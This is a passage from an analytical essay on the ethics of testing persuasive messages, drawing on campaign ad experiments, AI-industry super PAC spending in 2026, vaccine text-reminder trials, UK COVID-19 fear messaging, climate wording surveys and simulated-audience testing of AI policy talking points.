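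The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviation, which measures how much the advertisements' true effects varied, was roughly half the average each time. It was 1.4 points in 2018, after a small correction in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In 2020 it was 0.5 points in races below the presidency and 0.3 points in the presidential race.

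Suppose a Senate campaign makes five advertisements whose effects average 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected effect is 1.2 points if the campaign picks one at random and about 1.8 if it can identify the best of the five. Real tests contain errors, so the campaign would sometimes pick the wrong advertisement and the expected gain would be smaller.

A campaign can't easily get the same benefit from expertise. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for features that academics and consultants think matter, such as a negative tone, appeals to anger, new facts and the kind of person speaking. In 39 comparisons, only one feature, being "pushy", had a consistent, statistically significant effect from one election to the next. Pushy advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably win more votes.

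The researchers also simulated how many votes testing adds, assuming that a campaign normally spends $200 on advertising for each vote it gains. Testing added 1,581 votes with a budget of $1 million and 15,197 with $5 million, almost ten times as many for five times the money. Rich campaigns can afford more tests and can show the best advertisement to more people. Hewitt and colleagues find this troubling for democracy, and their concern would remain even if every advertisement were honest.

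### Whether small effects weaken the charge

An advertisement that persuades one or two viewers in a hundred seems to give a campaign little control over the public, and Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the effects are about 100 times smaller outside a survey. This is good evidence against the fear that testing gives campaigners such control.

It is much weaker evidence that they treat the public properly. A landlord who hides a leak from a hundred prospective tenants has behaved badly towards all of them, even if only one is fooled. If manipulation requires success, he manipulated one person and tried to manipulate the other ninety-nine. Small effects can also decide elections. In a state where five million people vote, persuading one voter in a thousand changes 5,000 votes.

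As with the two petition wordings, a small gain also does little to justify a misleading script. The figures come from contests between candidates, mostly in a country where voters have firm party loyalties. People's opinions about AI are less settled, so a message about AI may change them more.

### The AI advertisements of 2026

The AI industry paid for a great deal of political advertising in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the money passed through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as they work independently of the candidates. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. She describes two rival networks, each with separate groups for Democratic and Republican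 voters.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes AI rules that it thinks constrain innovation | Wants AI safety rules |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | The AI company Anthropic |
| Group aimed at Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Group aimed at Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

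Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. Public First's groups did much the same in Texas, where they backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred and changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

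The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas who had received a total of more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked groups. An advertisement in Oregon praised the Democrat Val Hoyle for fighting for local jobs and standing up to drug companies, according to the news site ArcaMax.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Think Big attacked Bores for "enabling ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. Yet one of the network's backers was a Palantir co-founder, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. Bores lost in June and said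 afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

It isn't clear from the advertisements whether anyone tested these particular lines, though testing is now routine. Swayable alone tested advertisements for Democrats in every Senate race that forecasters rated a toss-up before the 2020 and 2022 elections. But even if the groups wrote every line on instinct, they concealed the important fact that their money came from people who cared about AI regulation. A viewer in Utah could see that somebody wanted McAdams to win, but he had no way of guessing who had provided the money, even from a name like Think Big.

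This fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation better than an openly sponsored AI warning does. The groups could reply that a voter who dislikes Trump has a real reason to choose McAdams, whoever paid for the reminder. That is true, and it may clear them of tricking people about the candidate. But Jacobs and Shapiro's concern about accountability remains, because the voter may also be helping to decide AI policy without knowing it.

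Both networks also describe themselves in flattering ways. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI, a group with money from Leading the Future, built a mailing list mostly through paid advertisements and presented it as a grassroots movement. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the rival network, said it was fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the donation on elections. Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, has given about $24 million to its super PACs.

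Other groups were more open about their subject. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, announced that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat because Leading the Future had backed them (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, planned $4 million of advertisements attacking four Republicans for voting to block state AI laws. It chose that attack after polls it commissioned showed that the issue worried voters more than data centres did (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*).

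Tomorrow Together plainly based its campaign on opinion research, yet the campaign made its purpose clearer to voters than the praise for McAdams or Gober did. Its message could still mislead viewers into thinking that the four Republicans had voted only on a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, when they had voted for a large budget bill that included the ban. Adding a few words about the budget would correct that, though it might make the message less persuasive.

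### An industry test in Britain

The consultancy Teneo has published an unusually full account of how it tests arguments in favour of AI. Early in 2026, it surveyed 2,004 British adults. One sixth saw no argument, and the rest each read one of five short texts. All then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

Support was 45% in the group that read nothing and 56% among people who read that AI would improve public services, especially the National Health Service (NHS). It was 52% among readers of the text about making everyday life easier, and 48% and 46% among readers of the two about the economy. Among people who read that safeguards would keep AI safe, support was also 45%, although 63% of them found the text believable. Teneo rightly takes this as a warning against choosing messages by asking people which ones sound convincing.

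Its claim that only one argument changed minds is too strong. Each group had only about 330 people, so the true gain from the public services text could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The gap between 56% and 52% could easily be due to chance, and the best of five results tends to be partly luck.

Teneo also asked 502 technology professionals to predict which arguments would work. Only 21% picked the public services text, when random guessing among the five texts would have given 20%. Across six such questions about the public and members of parliament, fewer than 2% got more than half right, and senior staff did slightly worse than junior ones. Experts' theories had also done poorly when Hewitt and colleagues tested them.

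The trial measured support but did not check what readers had understood. The winning text said that AI would "help manage waiting lists", but one person who liked it looked forward to having "no waiting list". A comprehension question would have shown how many others had read the text as a promise to end waiting lists.

Another Teneo finding is more awkward for its clients. Of the technology professionals, 66% agreed that people would worry more about AI if they understood what it could do. If the professionals are right, a text that wins support by talking only about hospitals leads people to an opinion they would be less likely to hold with better information, which is Zaller's definition of manipulation. The professionals may be wrong, since they predicted the public's other reactions badly.

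### Whether opponents' testing justifies one's own

Campaigners who warn about AI can argue that they would be foolish not to test their messages when the industry tests its own. This is a fairly strong reason for testing, because if only one side finds out which of its arguments work, the public will hear a good version of that side's case and a clumsy version of the other. Testing is also cheap. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume, a trial the size of Teneo's would cost about $5,000. But air time costs millions, so a small group that tests well will still be at a disadvantage.

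The argument is much weaker as a defence of misleading people. If an AI company gives a voter one false impression and a campaigner gives him another in the opposite direction, the two errors will rarely cancel out. A voter who expects AI to abolish hospital queues and also thinks that most experts predict extinction is wrong about two different things, which doesn't give him a balanced view of AI.

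A better version of the argument claims that the two sides' methods differ because the facts support one side. In 2009, after the environmental group ecoAmerica recommended its own list of attractive phrases, Legal Planet asked whether "our spin" was as bad as "their spin" and decided that it wasn't. On this view, Luntz's memo was deplorable because he seemed to expect that voters who understood the facts would want regulation. The New Republic's *Frank Luntz On How To Pass A Climate Bill* reports that Luntz later worked with the Environmental Defense Fund on polling about how to pass a climate bill. Anyone who objects to his memo but not to that project must be objecting to something other than the polling.

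Many of the facts that a message leaves out are not in dispute, even though both sides of the AI debate believe that the facts favour them and neither can yet prove the other wrong about extinction. A campaigner can check whether readers know who paid for an advertisement, what a politician voted for, or how many experts share a prediction, regardless of what her opponents are testing.

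## Public health messages on vaccines and COVID-19

Health authorities also test the wording of their messages, and most people mind this less than when political campaigns do it. Many people who have nothing against vaccines never get round to having one. Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) note in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* that only 48% of American adults had a flu vaccination in the 2019–20 season. Health bodies run trials to find out which reminders get more people vaccinated.

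Tests can also catch misunderstandings. In *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022) recommend trying out important messages on their intended readers, including minority groups, to make sure people understand them. They don't object to persuasion in principle. One of their examples is an American advertising campaign that compared face masks to helmets and seat belts, after a survey showed that the comparison was effective. Masks were already compulsory in most public places, but only 66% of residents said they always wore one.

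### Why health bodies get more leeway

Many ethicists accept persuasion by health authorities under certain conditions. Oxman and colleagues think an authority should be confident that the benefits of the behaviour outweigh the drawbacks, and that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons for persuading them. A text reminder about flu vaccination, sent to someone who has booked a check-up, meets both conditions fairly easily, because she presumably wants to stay well and the text helps her do that.

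An AI campaign group shares with almost all of the public the goal of staying alive. But it asks for a law, a treaty or a halt to development, and people who agree about the danger can still reject the request because of its drawbacks. A well-informed person might support compulsory safety tests for new AI models but oppose a pause.

The difference between informing and persuading people also depends on the strength of the evidence. The advantages of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine clearly outweigh its disadvantages, so informing parents about it is nearly the same as persuading them. But for some women it isn't clear that the benefits of breast cancer screening outweigh the harms, so a leaflet designed to raise attendance looks quite different from one designed to help a woman decide. Warnings about extinction from AI resemble the screening case, but the evidence is weaker because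 there are no trial data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

Oxman and colleagues also think persuasion is easier to justify when a person's choice could hurt others, as with drunk driving or spreading an infection. AI campaigners can say that reckless development endangers everyone. That is a good reason to pressure AI companies but a weaker reason to pressure the public. Unlike someone who refuses to isolate and may infect her neighbours, a person who refuses to sign a petition adds almost nothing to the risk from AI.

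Health authorities are also more accountable than campaign groups. A university ethics board approved the American flu trials, and after the pandemic a British public inquiry made the government's scientific advisers explain themselves in writing. A campaign group answers mainly to its donors, and nobody can make it publish its rejected drafts.

Oxman and colleagues point out that rules against misleading advertising often bind companies but not health authorities. The US Food and Drug Administration made the producers of two flu drugs, Relenza and Tamiflu, state on the label that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications, but the CDC could still claim that they reduced complications and saved lives.

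### "Reserved for you"

The best-known tests of vaccine reminders come from Katherine Milkman, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues. In autumn 2020 they ran a "megastudy", a large experiment that compares many teams' ideas on the same population and outcome. Two health systems in the north-eastern United States texted patients with upcoming routine appointments, and the researchers used medical records to see who got a flu shot.

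The trial compared 19 sets of messages on 47,306 patients, some of whom got no text about flu. Slides from IZ Summit Partners (2023) give examples. One message invited patients to dedicate their shot to a loved one, another offered a joke about the flu, and a third said that a shot "has been reserved for you".

In the comparison group, 42% of patients got a flu vaccine. The 19 text messages raised that by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the most effective one raised it by 4.6. It consisted of two plain reminders, and the second said that a flu vaccine had been reserved for the patient's appointment. Since the best of 19 results is usually partly luck, the researchers also calculated a more cautious estimate of 2.8 points. A message with a picture of a dog telling a cat a joke was among the least effective. However, the differences between messages were so small that all 19 might have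 worked equally well.

*A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022) covers 74,811 adults over the whole flu season, up to March 2021. The messages raised vaccination rates by an average of 1.8 percentage points. A message with the words "reserved for you" again had the largest effect, an increase of 3.1 points.

Milkman's team also tested 22 messages on 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that the most effective approaches included telling people that a flu shot was "waiting" for them and sending several reminders. Every message worked better than sending none, according to *A guide to megastudies*. More recently, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) again found that reminders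 work.

Buttenheim and colleagues, who wrote one of the "reserved" messages, explain that they chose the phrase because it presents vaccination as the expected thing to do, draws on people's habit of returning favours, and makes patients feel that the dose already belongs to them. To strengthen that feeling, they added the words "your flu dose" to a photograph of a vaccine vial. They don't mention any clinic setting doses aside. If the clinics simply had plenty in stock, the message was true only in the loose sense that a dose would be available when the patient came in.

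In one way this hardly matters, because the patient does find a vaccine at her appointment, and what is in the clinic's fridge doesn't affect whether the vaccine is good for her. But a patient who takes the phrase literally may come in because she believes that her dose will otherwise go to waste, or that someone has gone to some trouble for her. Those beliefs would be false, and the researchers chose the phrase partly because they expected such feelings to influence people.

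Buttenheim and colleagues also measured how much the phrase added by comparing it with a nearly identical text that said flu shots "will be available".

| Message | Patients vaccinated |
|---|---|
| "Reserved for you" | 34.6% |
| "Available" | 33.2% |
| No text about flu | 31.3% |

The 1.4-point difference between the two texts could easily be due to chance, although the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. If it is real, the phrase brings in 14 more people for every thousand who get a text. That gain is worthwhile because the message costs almost nothing, but a clinic could probably achieve it honestly by setting aside a labelled dose for each patient. An AI campaigner who writes "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity" has no similar option, because she can't make experts agree.

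A health system that looked only at which message did best overall would also have missed a difference between white and Black patients. Among white patients, 36.2% of those sent the "reserved" message got the vaccine, compared with 31.2% of those sent no text. Among Black patients, the figures were 30.4% and 32.4%, so the message apparently did not increase vaccination among them.

### Raising the sense of threat

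Fear was central to a dispute over the British government's response to COVID-19. The dispute concerns SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists who advised SAGE, the government's emergency science committee. On 22 March 2020, the day before the first national lockdown, SPI-B listed ten ways to get more people to keep their distance. The list appears in *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures* (2020), which the government later published.

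One option was to increase the "perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people by "using hard-hitting emotional messaging". The advisers thought many people didn't feel threatened enough, perhaps because few people in their age group were dying. They said such messages would work only if they also made clear how people could reduce the danger.

SPI-B rated each option on six criteria. It judged raising the sense of threat to be highly acceptable, practicable and affordable, and highly effective if the government combined it with other options. Michie (2023) explains in *First Witness Statement of Professor Susan Michie* that "acceptability" meant acceptability to everyone affected, and that the group rated it by expert judgement. SPI-B therefore had not tested any frightening messages on the public when it concluded that people would accept them. It warned in the paper that it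 had worked fast and that few people had reviewed the work.

The ratings also favour making people feel more responsible for others over making them feel more threatened. The two options got the same scores except on side effects, where SPI-B expected responsibility to do good and thought threat might do harm. The advisers might answer that they never meant the government to choose just one, since they expected different people to respond to different appeals.

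Dodsworth, Ahearne and colleagues (2024), in *The Three Rs of Fear Messaging in a Global Pandemic*, make the fullest case against the advice. They argue that many of the "complacent" people were young and healthy and had judged their risk correctly, so frightening them would make their beliefs less accurate. They also point to a 2013 review of fear messages, which SPI-B had cited, that concluded that mass media campaigns should probably avoid stressing bad consequences and, if they couldn't, should at least not be threatening or emotional.

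These are good objections. The first leaves out the danger that a healthy young person posed to others, but an honest warning about that danger would have described other people's risk rather than her own. Dodsworth and colleagues are less convincing when they link fear messages to the rise in anxiety among young people, because lockdowns, closed schools and the virus could all have caused it. Their example of a bad slogan, "Don't kill Granny", which ran in Preston, is an appeal to responsibility, so such appeals can evidently be as harsh as threats.

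The advisers' main defence is that ministers who used fear were going against what their scientists had advised. Reicher, Drury and colleagues made this case in a 2023 editorial, *The UK government's attempt to frighten people into covid protective behaviours*. They wrote that frightening people is "generally an ineffective way of persuading them" to protect their health, a claim that the blog post *behavioural science at its worst* (2024) quotes and disputes. They also argued that warnings do work when people know how to stay safe and have the means to do it. Michie, who co-wrote the editorial, told the inquiry that SPI-B often preferred helping people to punishing them, because most wanted to follow the rules but some couldn't afford to isolate.

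This defence is partly right. SPI-B's March paper did ask for practical help, and ministers sometimes ignored their advisers. The Independent reports that SPI-B members were shocked when Boris Johnson adopted the slogan "stay alert", and that an official had complained that a few Downing Street advisers kept new slogans to themselves. But SPI-B had mentioned raising the sense of threat before. Its *role of behavioural science in the coronavirus outbreak*, from earlier in March, lists "increasing risk perceptions" among the things that might help people comply.

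James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, conceded that the wording of the March paper was unfortunate. According to Dodsworth and colleagues, he also told the inquiry that judging the ethics of the options was a job for a separate government advisory group, which turned out to have little influence on the response. The Trumpet's *Use of fear to control behaviour in Covid crisis was ‘totalitarian’* quotes Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on SPI-B, as saying afterwards that "using fear as a means of control is not ethical".

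Rubin's position is more reasonable than Frank Luntz's claim to be only "a language guy", because an ethics group did exist. But Rubin's position still left a gap, and a campaign organisation could easily end up with the same one if its pollster measured alarm, its writers used the results, and each assumed that someone else was checking whether the alarm was justified.

Public accountability also came late. The copy of the March paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) is marked not to be shared beyond the government and SAGE, so people could not object to the plan while the government was deciding whether to adopt it.

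### Informing rather than persuading

In 2020 Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and their colleagues proposed a different approach. They wrote five rules for communicating evidence, which Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, set out in a table:

- Inform people, rather than persuade them.
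- Offer balance, but not false balance. A writer gives both benefits and risks, and makes clear which way the evidence points.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate against misinformation, by correcting likely misunderstandings before people meet them.

On this approach, a message succeeds if readers understand the evidence and can judge how far to rely on it, whatever they then decide. Plus' *be clear be trustworthy*, a writing guide that draws on Spiegelhalter's work, adds that communicators can't expect an audience to trust them and should aim to be trustworthy instead. A writer can therefore use message testing to check whether people understand a vaccine's side effects, but she can't leave them out because the shorter version gets more people vaccinated.

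A balanced text takes longer to read, and somebody must still decide which facts to include. Oxman and colleagues note that many people just want clear instructions, and that candour may widen inequalities if some groups are less able to find or use the details. They suggest putting the main message first and making the evidence easy to find.

### What openness costs

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, and others read messages that openly described its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

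Petersen argues that the loss of acceptance is less serious than it looks. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, he calls the resulting hesitancy "reason-based", meaning that an authority can still explain to hesitant people why the vaccine may be worth having anyway. He also expects trust to help when people need another dose or another pandemic arrives. That is plausible, but during an epidemic a person who hesitates for two months may catch the disease before hearing the explanation.

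Openness doesn't always have this drawback. Kerr and colleagues took a text from the National Health Service website that called COVID-19 vaccines safe and effective, and rewrote it to follow the five rules. They included figures for effectiveness and side effects, and described what scientists didn't yet know. Among nearly 2,000 unvaccinated British adults, neither trust nor willingness to have the vaccine differed significantly between the two versions. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the rewritten version more.

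Their second experiment, on 1,034 adults, used arguments for building a nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but the persuasive text produced more support for the power station. A campaign that measured only support would have chosen the persuasive text without learning that readers trusted it less.

An overconfident claim can also do damage later, when people hear that it was wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well vaccines worked, followed by information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident version. The experiment was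 small, but it is some of the best support for Petersen's view that candour is beneficial over time.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, in which almost 35% said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these blamed messages they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, from November 2025, still concludes that openness about the evidence, including how certain it is, doesn't undermine public trust.

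A 2026 study complicates that conclusion. The CDC's website used to say that there is no link between vaccines and autism. Under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr, it began to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. Researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old version, the new version or neither, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. People who read the new version judged vaccines to be riskier. Reading it also lowered their intention to vaccinate, according to *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), and reduced their trust in the CDC, according to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine.

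The new text leads readers to think that scientists regard the question as open, though it reads as a disclosure of uncertainty. Its statement would be true of almost anything, because studies can never completely rule out a very small effect. The researchers told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that authorities should express uncertainty in proportion to the whole body of evidence. They also want authorities to document new messages openly, check them against that evidence and, where possible, test them before publication. Such tests protect readers because they can show when a technically accurate sentence leaves a false impression.

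If a health authority admits to vaccine side effects only because a trial found that admissions raise trust, it will stop when another trial finds the opposite. On Michael Klenk's account, admitting to them for that reason would be manipulative even if every word was honest.

### When the experts disagree

Once millions of people have taken a vaccine, a health authority can often say how many in a million had a serious side effect. AI campaigners have no comparable figure for the risk of extinction. The wide spread of answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers reflects disagreement about how AI will develop and whether people can control it.

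This makes the reassuring findings about openness harder to apply. Kerr and colleagues mostly expressed uncertainty as numerical ranges, and they note that in other experiments messages with conflicting or changing information have sometimes lost credibility. A fair summary of expert opinion on AI has to say that experts disagree, so a campaigner who gives one may lose some trust as well as some signatures.

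She can't avoid the problem by saying only that experts "can't rule out" extinction. Like the new text on the CDC's website, that statement is true but gives no indication of likelihood. A company's statement that nobody has proved AI to be dangerous has the same flaw, though it suggests safety rather than danger. The CDC researchers' advice to keep uncertainty in proportion is also harder to follow here, because specialists have no shared view to measure it against. Reporting the middle and spread of their estimates is probably the best substitute.

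Campaigners don't have to stay neutral when experts disagree. Oxman and colleagues accept that an urgent and credible threat of serious harm can justify persuasion despite important uncertainties, as long as the authority acknowledges those uncertainties and responds proportionately. People who think AI could soon kill everyone will say this describes their case exactly. Their opponents will dispute how credible or urgent the threat is, and message testing can't settle that dispute.

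However, she can present the evidence fairly and still ask for something. Kerr and colleagues suggest that a message could follow all their recommendations about evidence and also openly recommend a course of action, though they haven't tested such a message. In a petition, she might give the survey figures, say that researchers disagree, and then argue that even a 5% chance of disaster is reason enough for compulsory safety tests. Readers who think the chance is far lower could see which step of the argument to reject.

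The use of fear transfers less easily from public health to warnings about AI. SPI-B thought that a frightening message had to give people something they could do to reduce the threat, and in March 2020 people could make themselves safer immediately by staying at home. Someone frightened by a warning about extinction can sign a petition or write to their member of parliament, but their own danger would barely change.

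## Climate campaigns and the words they chose

Climate campaigners, like AI risk campaigners, have the difficulty of warning about a global danger that no single listener can do much about, but they have been testing their wording for much longer. Frank Luntz's advice to say "climate change" served politicians who wanted less regulation. Groups that want more regulation now run large tests too, and writers on AI policy have begun to borrow the results.

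### A survey in 23 countries

The Potential Energy Coalition is a nonprofit marketing firm that promotes action on climate change. In 2023 it surveyed nearly 60,000 adults in 23 countries, with help from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication. The respondents had opted into online panels and answered between June and August, according to *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition* (Hadwen, 2023).

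Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports on a survey that included a randomised message experiment. A message about protecting future generations raised strong support for government action by 11 percentage points compared with reading no message, and one about holding polluters accountable raised it by 7.

The finding that AI campaigners cite is about the wording of particular policies. Yoder's *Most People Globally Support ‘Whatever It Takes’ to Limit Climate Change* reports that wordings with "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" got 9 points less support on average than wordings without them. The Hill's *Broad global majorities support urgent climate action* quotes the coalition's researchers as saying the gap was "up to 20 points" in extreme cases.

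The example that journalists picked out was gas appliances:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| "Banning" gas appliances in buildings | 54% |
| A mandate to replace gas stoves with electric ones | 70% |
| As better technologies arrive, "we should require their use in all new buildings and construction" | 74% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 20 points, so this is probably one of the extreme cases. None of the three proposals contains the word "standards". The middle proposal also fits poorly with the theory that people dislike the language of compulsion, because it did almost as well as the last. *One meme to rule them all* (Hatch, 2024) describes the middle proposal differently, as a mandate that builders install "the latest clean technology", but it is still a mandate.

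Potential Energy's later *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) does recommend replacing "bans/mandates" with "standards/incentives", which it says polls far better. That may well be true, but the figures of 9 and 20 points come from comparing proposals that contained restrictive words with proposals that didn't. They don't show what happens when a writer changes only the word "ban" to "standards".

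### Whether the wordings describe one policy

The Hill says that the three statements about gas express roughly the same policy, but they differ in ways that matter to a homeowner. A ban on gas appliances in buildings sounds as though it would take away the stove she already has. A rule about new construction would not affect her stove, and because it doesn't mention gas, a builder who installed an efficient new gas boiler could claim to have obeyed it. Someone who rejects the first proposal and accepts the last may simply want to keep her stove, and may not be responding to the word "ban" at all.

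The coalition sometimes describes the finding as one about policies. Its slides in Climate XChange's *Reframing Climate Communications* (2026) call bans, limits and phaseouts "the least popular policies tested". Among right-leaning Americans, only about 20% supported phasing out fossil fuels, while most supported subsidies for clean energy, which is a different policy and not just a different wording. People also accepted some limits. About 76% agreed that the world shares a responsibility to limit carbon pollution, though the statement also mentioned protecting the communities most at risk, which may have increased agreement.

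If the proposals differ, the extra 20 points are support for something else. A campaigner who finds that 74% of people want better technology in new buildings, and then tells a minister that 74% want to get rid of gas, has misled the minister about public opinion, even if she never misled any voters.

A fair test of the word "ban" would describe the same policy with and without it. One group could read "From 2030 the law should ban the sale of new gas boilers", and another "From 2030 new boilers should have to meet a standard that no gas boiler can meet". Researchers could then ask both groups whether shops could still sell new gas boilers in 2031. If the second version gained support only among people who thought shops could, it did so by confusing them.

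A newer study doesn't settle the matter. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) paid the coalition to survey 83,971 adults in six countries in late 2025, and it reports that messages about bans and mandates again did badly and reduced support. But none of the 11 messages in the randomised trial was about a ban, and the Foundation says the only message in the whole study that lowered support was an appeal to unity shown to British respondents. The finding about bans presumably comes from another part of the research and could again reflect dislike of the policies.

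In the coalition's 2025 study, messages about the consequences of climate change were about twice as effective as messages about jobs and innovation. John Marshall, who leads the coalition, has long told campaigners to stop using the "side door" and talk about climate change directly. His evidence therefore supports being frank about the danger but describing the remedy in softer terms. An AI campaigner who did both would tell people plainly that they might die but be vague about what she wanted the government to do.

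### When "standards" is the better word

The best defence of "standards" is that it is often more accurate than "ban". If a bill required companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities and let them release any model that passed, it would set a standard, and a supporter who called it a ban would mislead people. If she had been using "ban" loosely, out of anger or habit, a message test could help her by prompting her to ask whether she meant it.

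Every standard forbids something. An electrical code forbids dangerous wiring, but nobody calls it a ban on wiring, because electricians can follow the code and keep working. A good way to choose between "standards" and "ban" is to ask what a company could still do if it complied. Under a pause on training larger models, a company could not train one however careful it was, so calling the law "standards" would hide its main effect.

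Some proposals fall between a standard and a ban. A law might say that nobody may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without first proving that humans could control it. This is written as a standard, but it would act as a ban for as long as no company could supply the proof. A campaigner who expects that should say so, for example by writing that companies must first show that people would stay in control, "which none of them can do today".

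Marshall told Yoder that campaigners should favour "the messages that get us the wins" over those that make them feel good about themselves. This is sensible advice when choosing between two accurate descriptions, but poor advice when the popular description is inaccurate, even for a campaigner who cares only about winning. Her opponents will tell voters what the bill would prohibit, and a politician who backed it for its poll numbers may then abandon it.

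### Safe to Say's rewrite of an AI message

Safe to Say gives free talking points to people who want AI regulation. A communications strategist who spent four years in federal policy communications designed its method and runs the project. Its home page, *The other side tests its messaging. You should too*, presents the climate finding in its strongest form, as the effect of "switching one word" from "ban" to "standards".

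The project shows how it would apply this to AI in *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you*. The first draft criticizes AI companies for spending $175 million on super PACs and concludes, "We need to ban this kind of spending". The second concludes, "We need standards for AI". According to a note beside the change, "standards" outperforms "ban" or "regulation" by 9 to 20 points.

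The first draft asks for a ban on political spending, and the second asks for safety rules for AI. A person could easily want one without the other. Although Safe to Say says that the core facts never changed during the rewriting, the demand changed completely.

Some of the facts changed as well. The second draft said that OpenAI backed one super PAC and Anthropic gave money to the other. The final draft leaves this out and says that the AI industry spent the $175 million "instead of meeting standards". Since the network Anthropic funds wants AI safety rules, this will mislead readers about the purpose of much of the money. The total is also doubtful. Safe to Say says the groups spent it on the 2026 primaries, whereas Sledge counted $50.7 million. The larger figure may include money the groups had raised but not yet spent.

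An accuracy filter would probably have caught these problems. Safe to Say gives a reason for every edit, which most campaigns don't, but nearly all the reasons are about how an audience will react.

### Simulated audiences

Safe to Say tests its drafts on AI simulations of 17 kinds of reader, including congressional staff, reporters and several segments of the public, rather than on the public itself. Its *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* explains that the simulation first estimates whether such a reader would pay attention to the message, then produces a fuller reaction. It also simulates a staffer describing the message to a colleague, who tells a partner, who tells a friend. When the first draft went through this chain, the $175 million figure disappeared and only a vague complaint about corporate donations remained.

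One advantage of this method is speed, since by the project's account campaigners have only a day or two before the public settles on a view of an event. Another is that the retelling exercise resembles a comprehension test, because it shows which facts get lost.

The simulated readers can't provide independent evidence, because Safe to Say bases them on published research that includes the climate survey. If the simulated conservatives prefer "standards", that preference may only reflect what the project already believed about the survey. A misreading of the survey would then appear to have independent support.

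Real readers also misread messages in surprising ways. One Briton in Teneo's trial looked forward to having no waiting list. An AI model could invent a misreading like that, but a campaigner would still have to ask real people to learn how common it is. A real participant can also object that the message talks down to her, or ask why the campaign has stopped calling for a ban she would support.

Safe to Say admits much of this in *Who builds this — and why*, which calls simulated testing "a screening tool, not a prediction engine" and says a person overrides the scores when a popular message relies on something known to backfire later. These limits are sensible, but the project doesn't keep to them in its advertising. The home page offers "Zero guesswork", and the page with the rewrite says the tested message "changes minds". The account of the method doesn't compare the simulated reactions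 with those of real people, so it can't support either claim.

### Orders and invitations on Facebook

Shreedhar's trial with Extinction Rebellion involved many real people, but it judged the advertisements by people's clicks rather than their stated opinions. She and her colleagues Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters had first asked for opinions in focus groups, where most participants preferred the polite messages.

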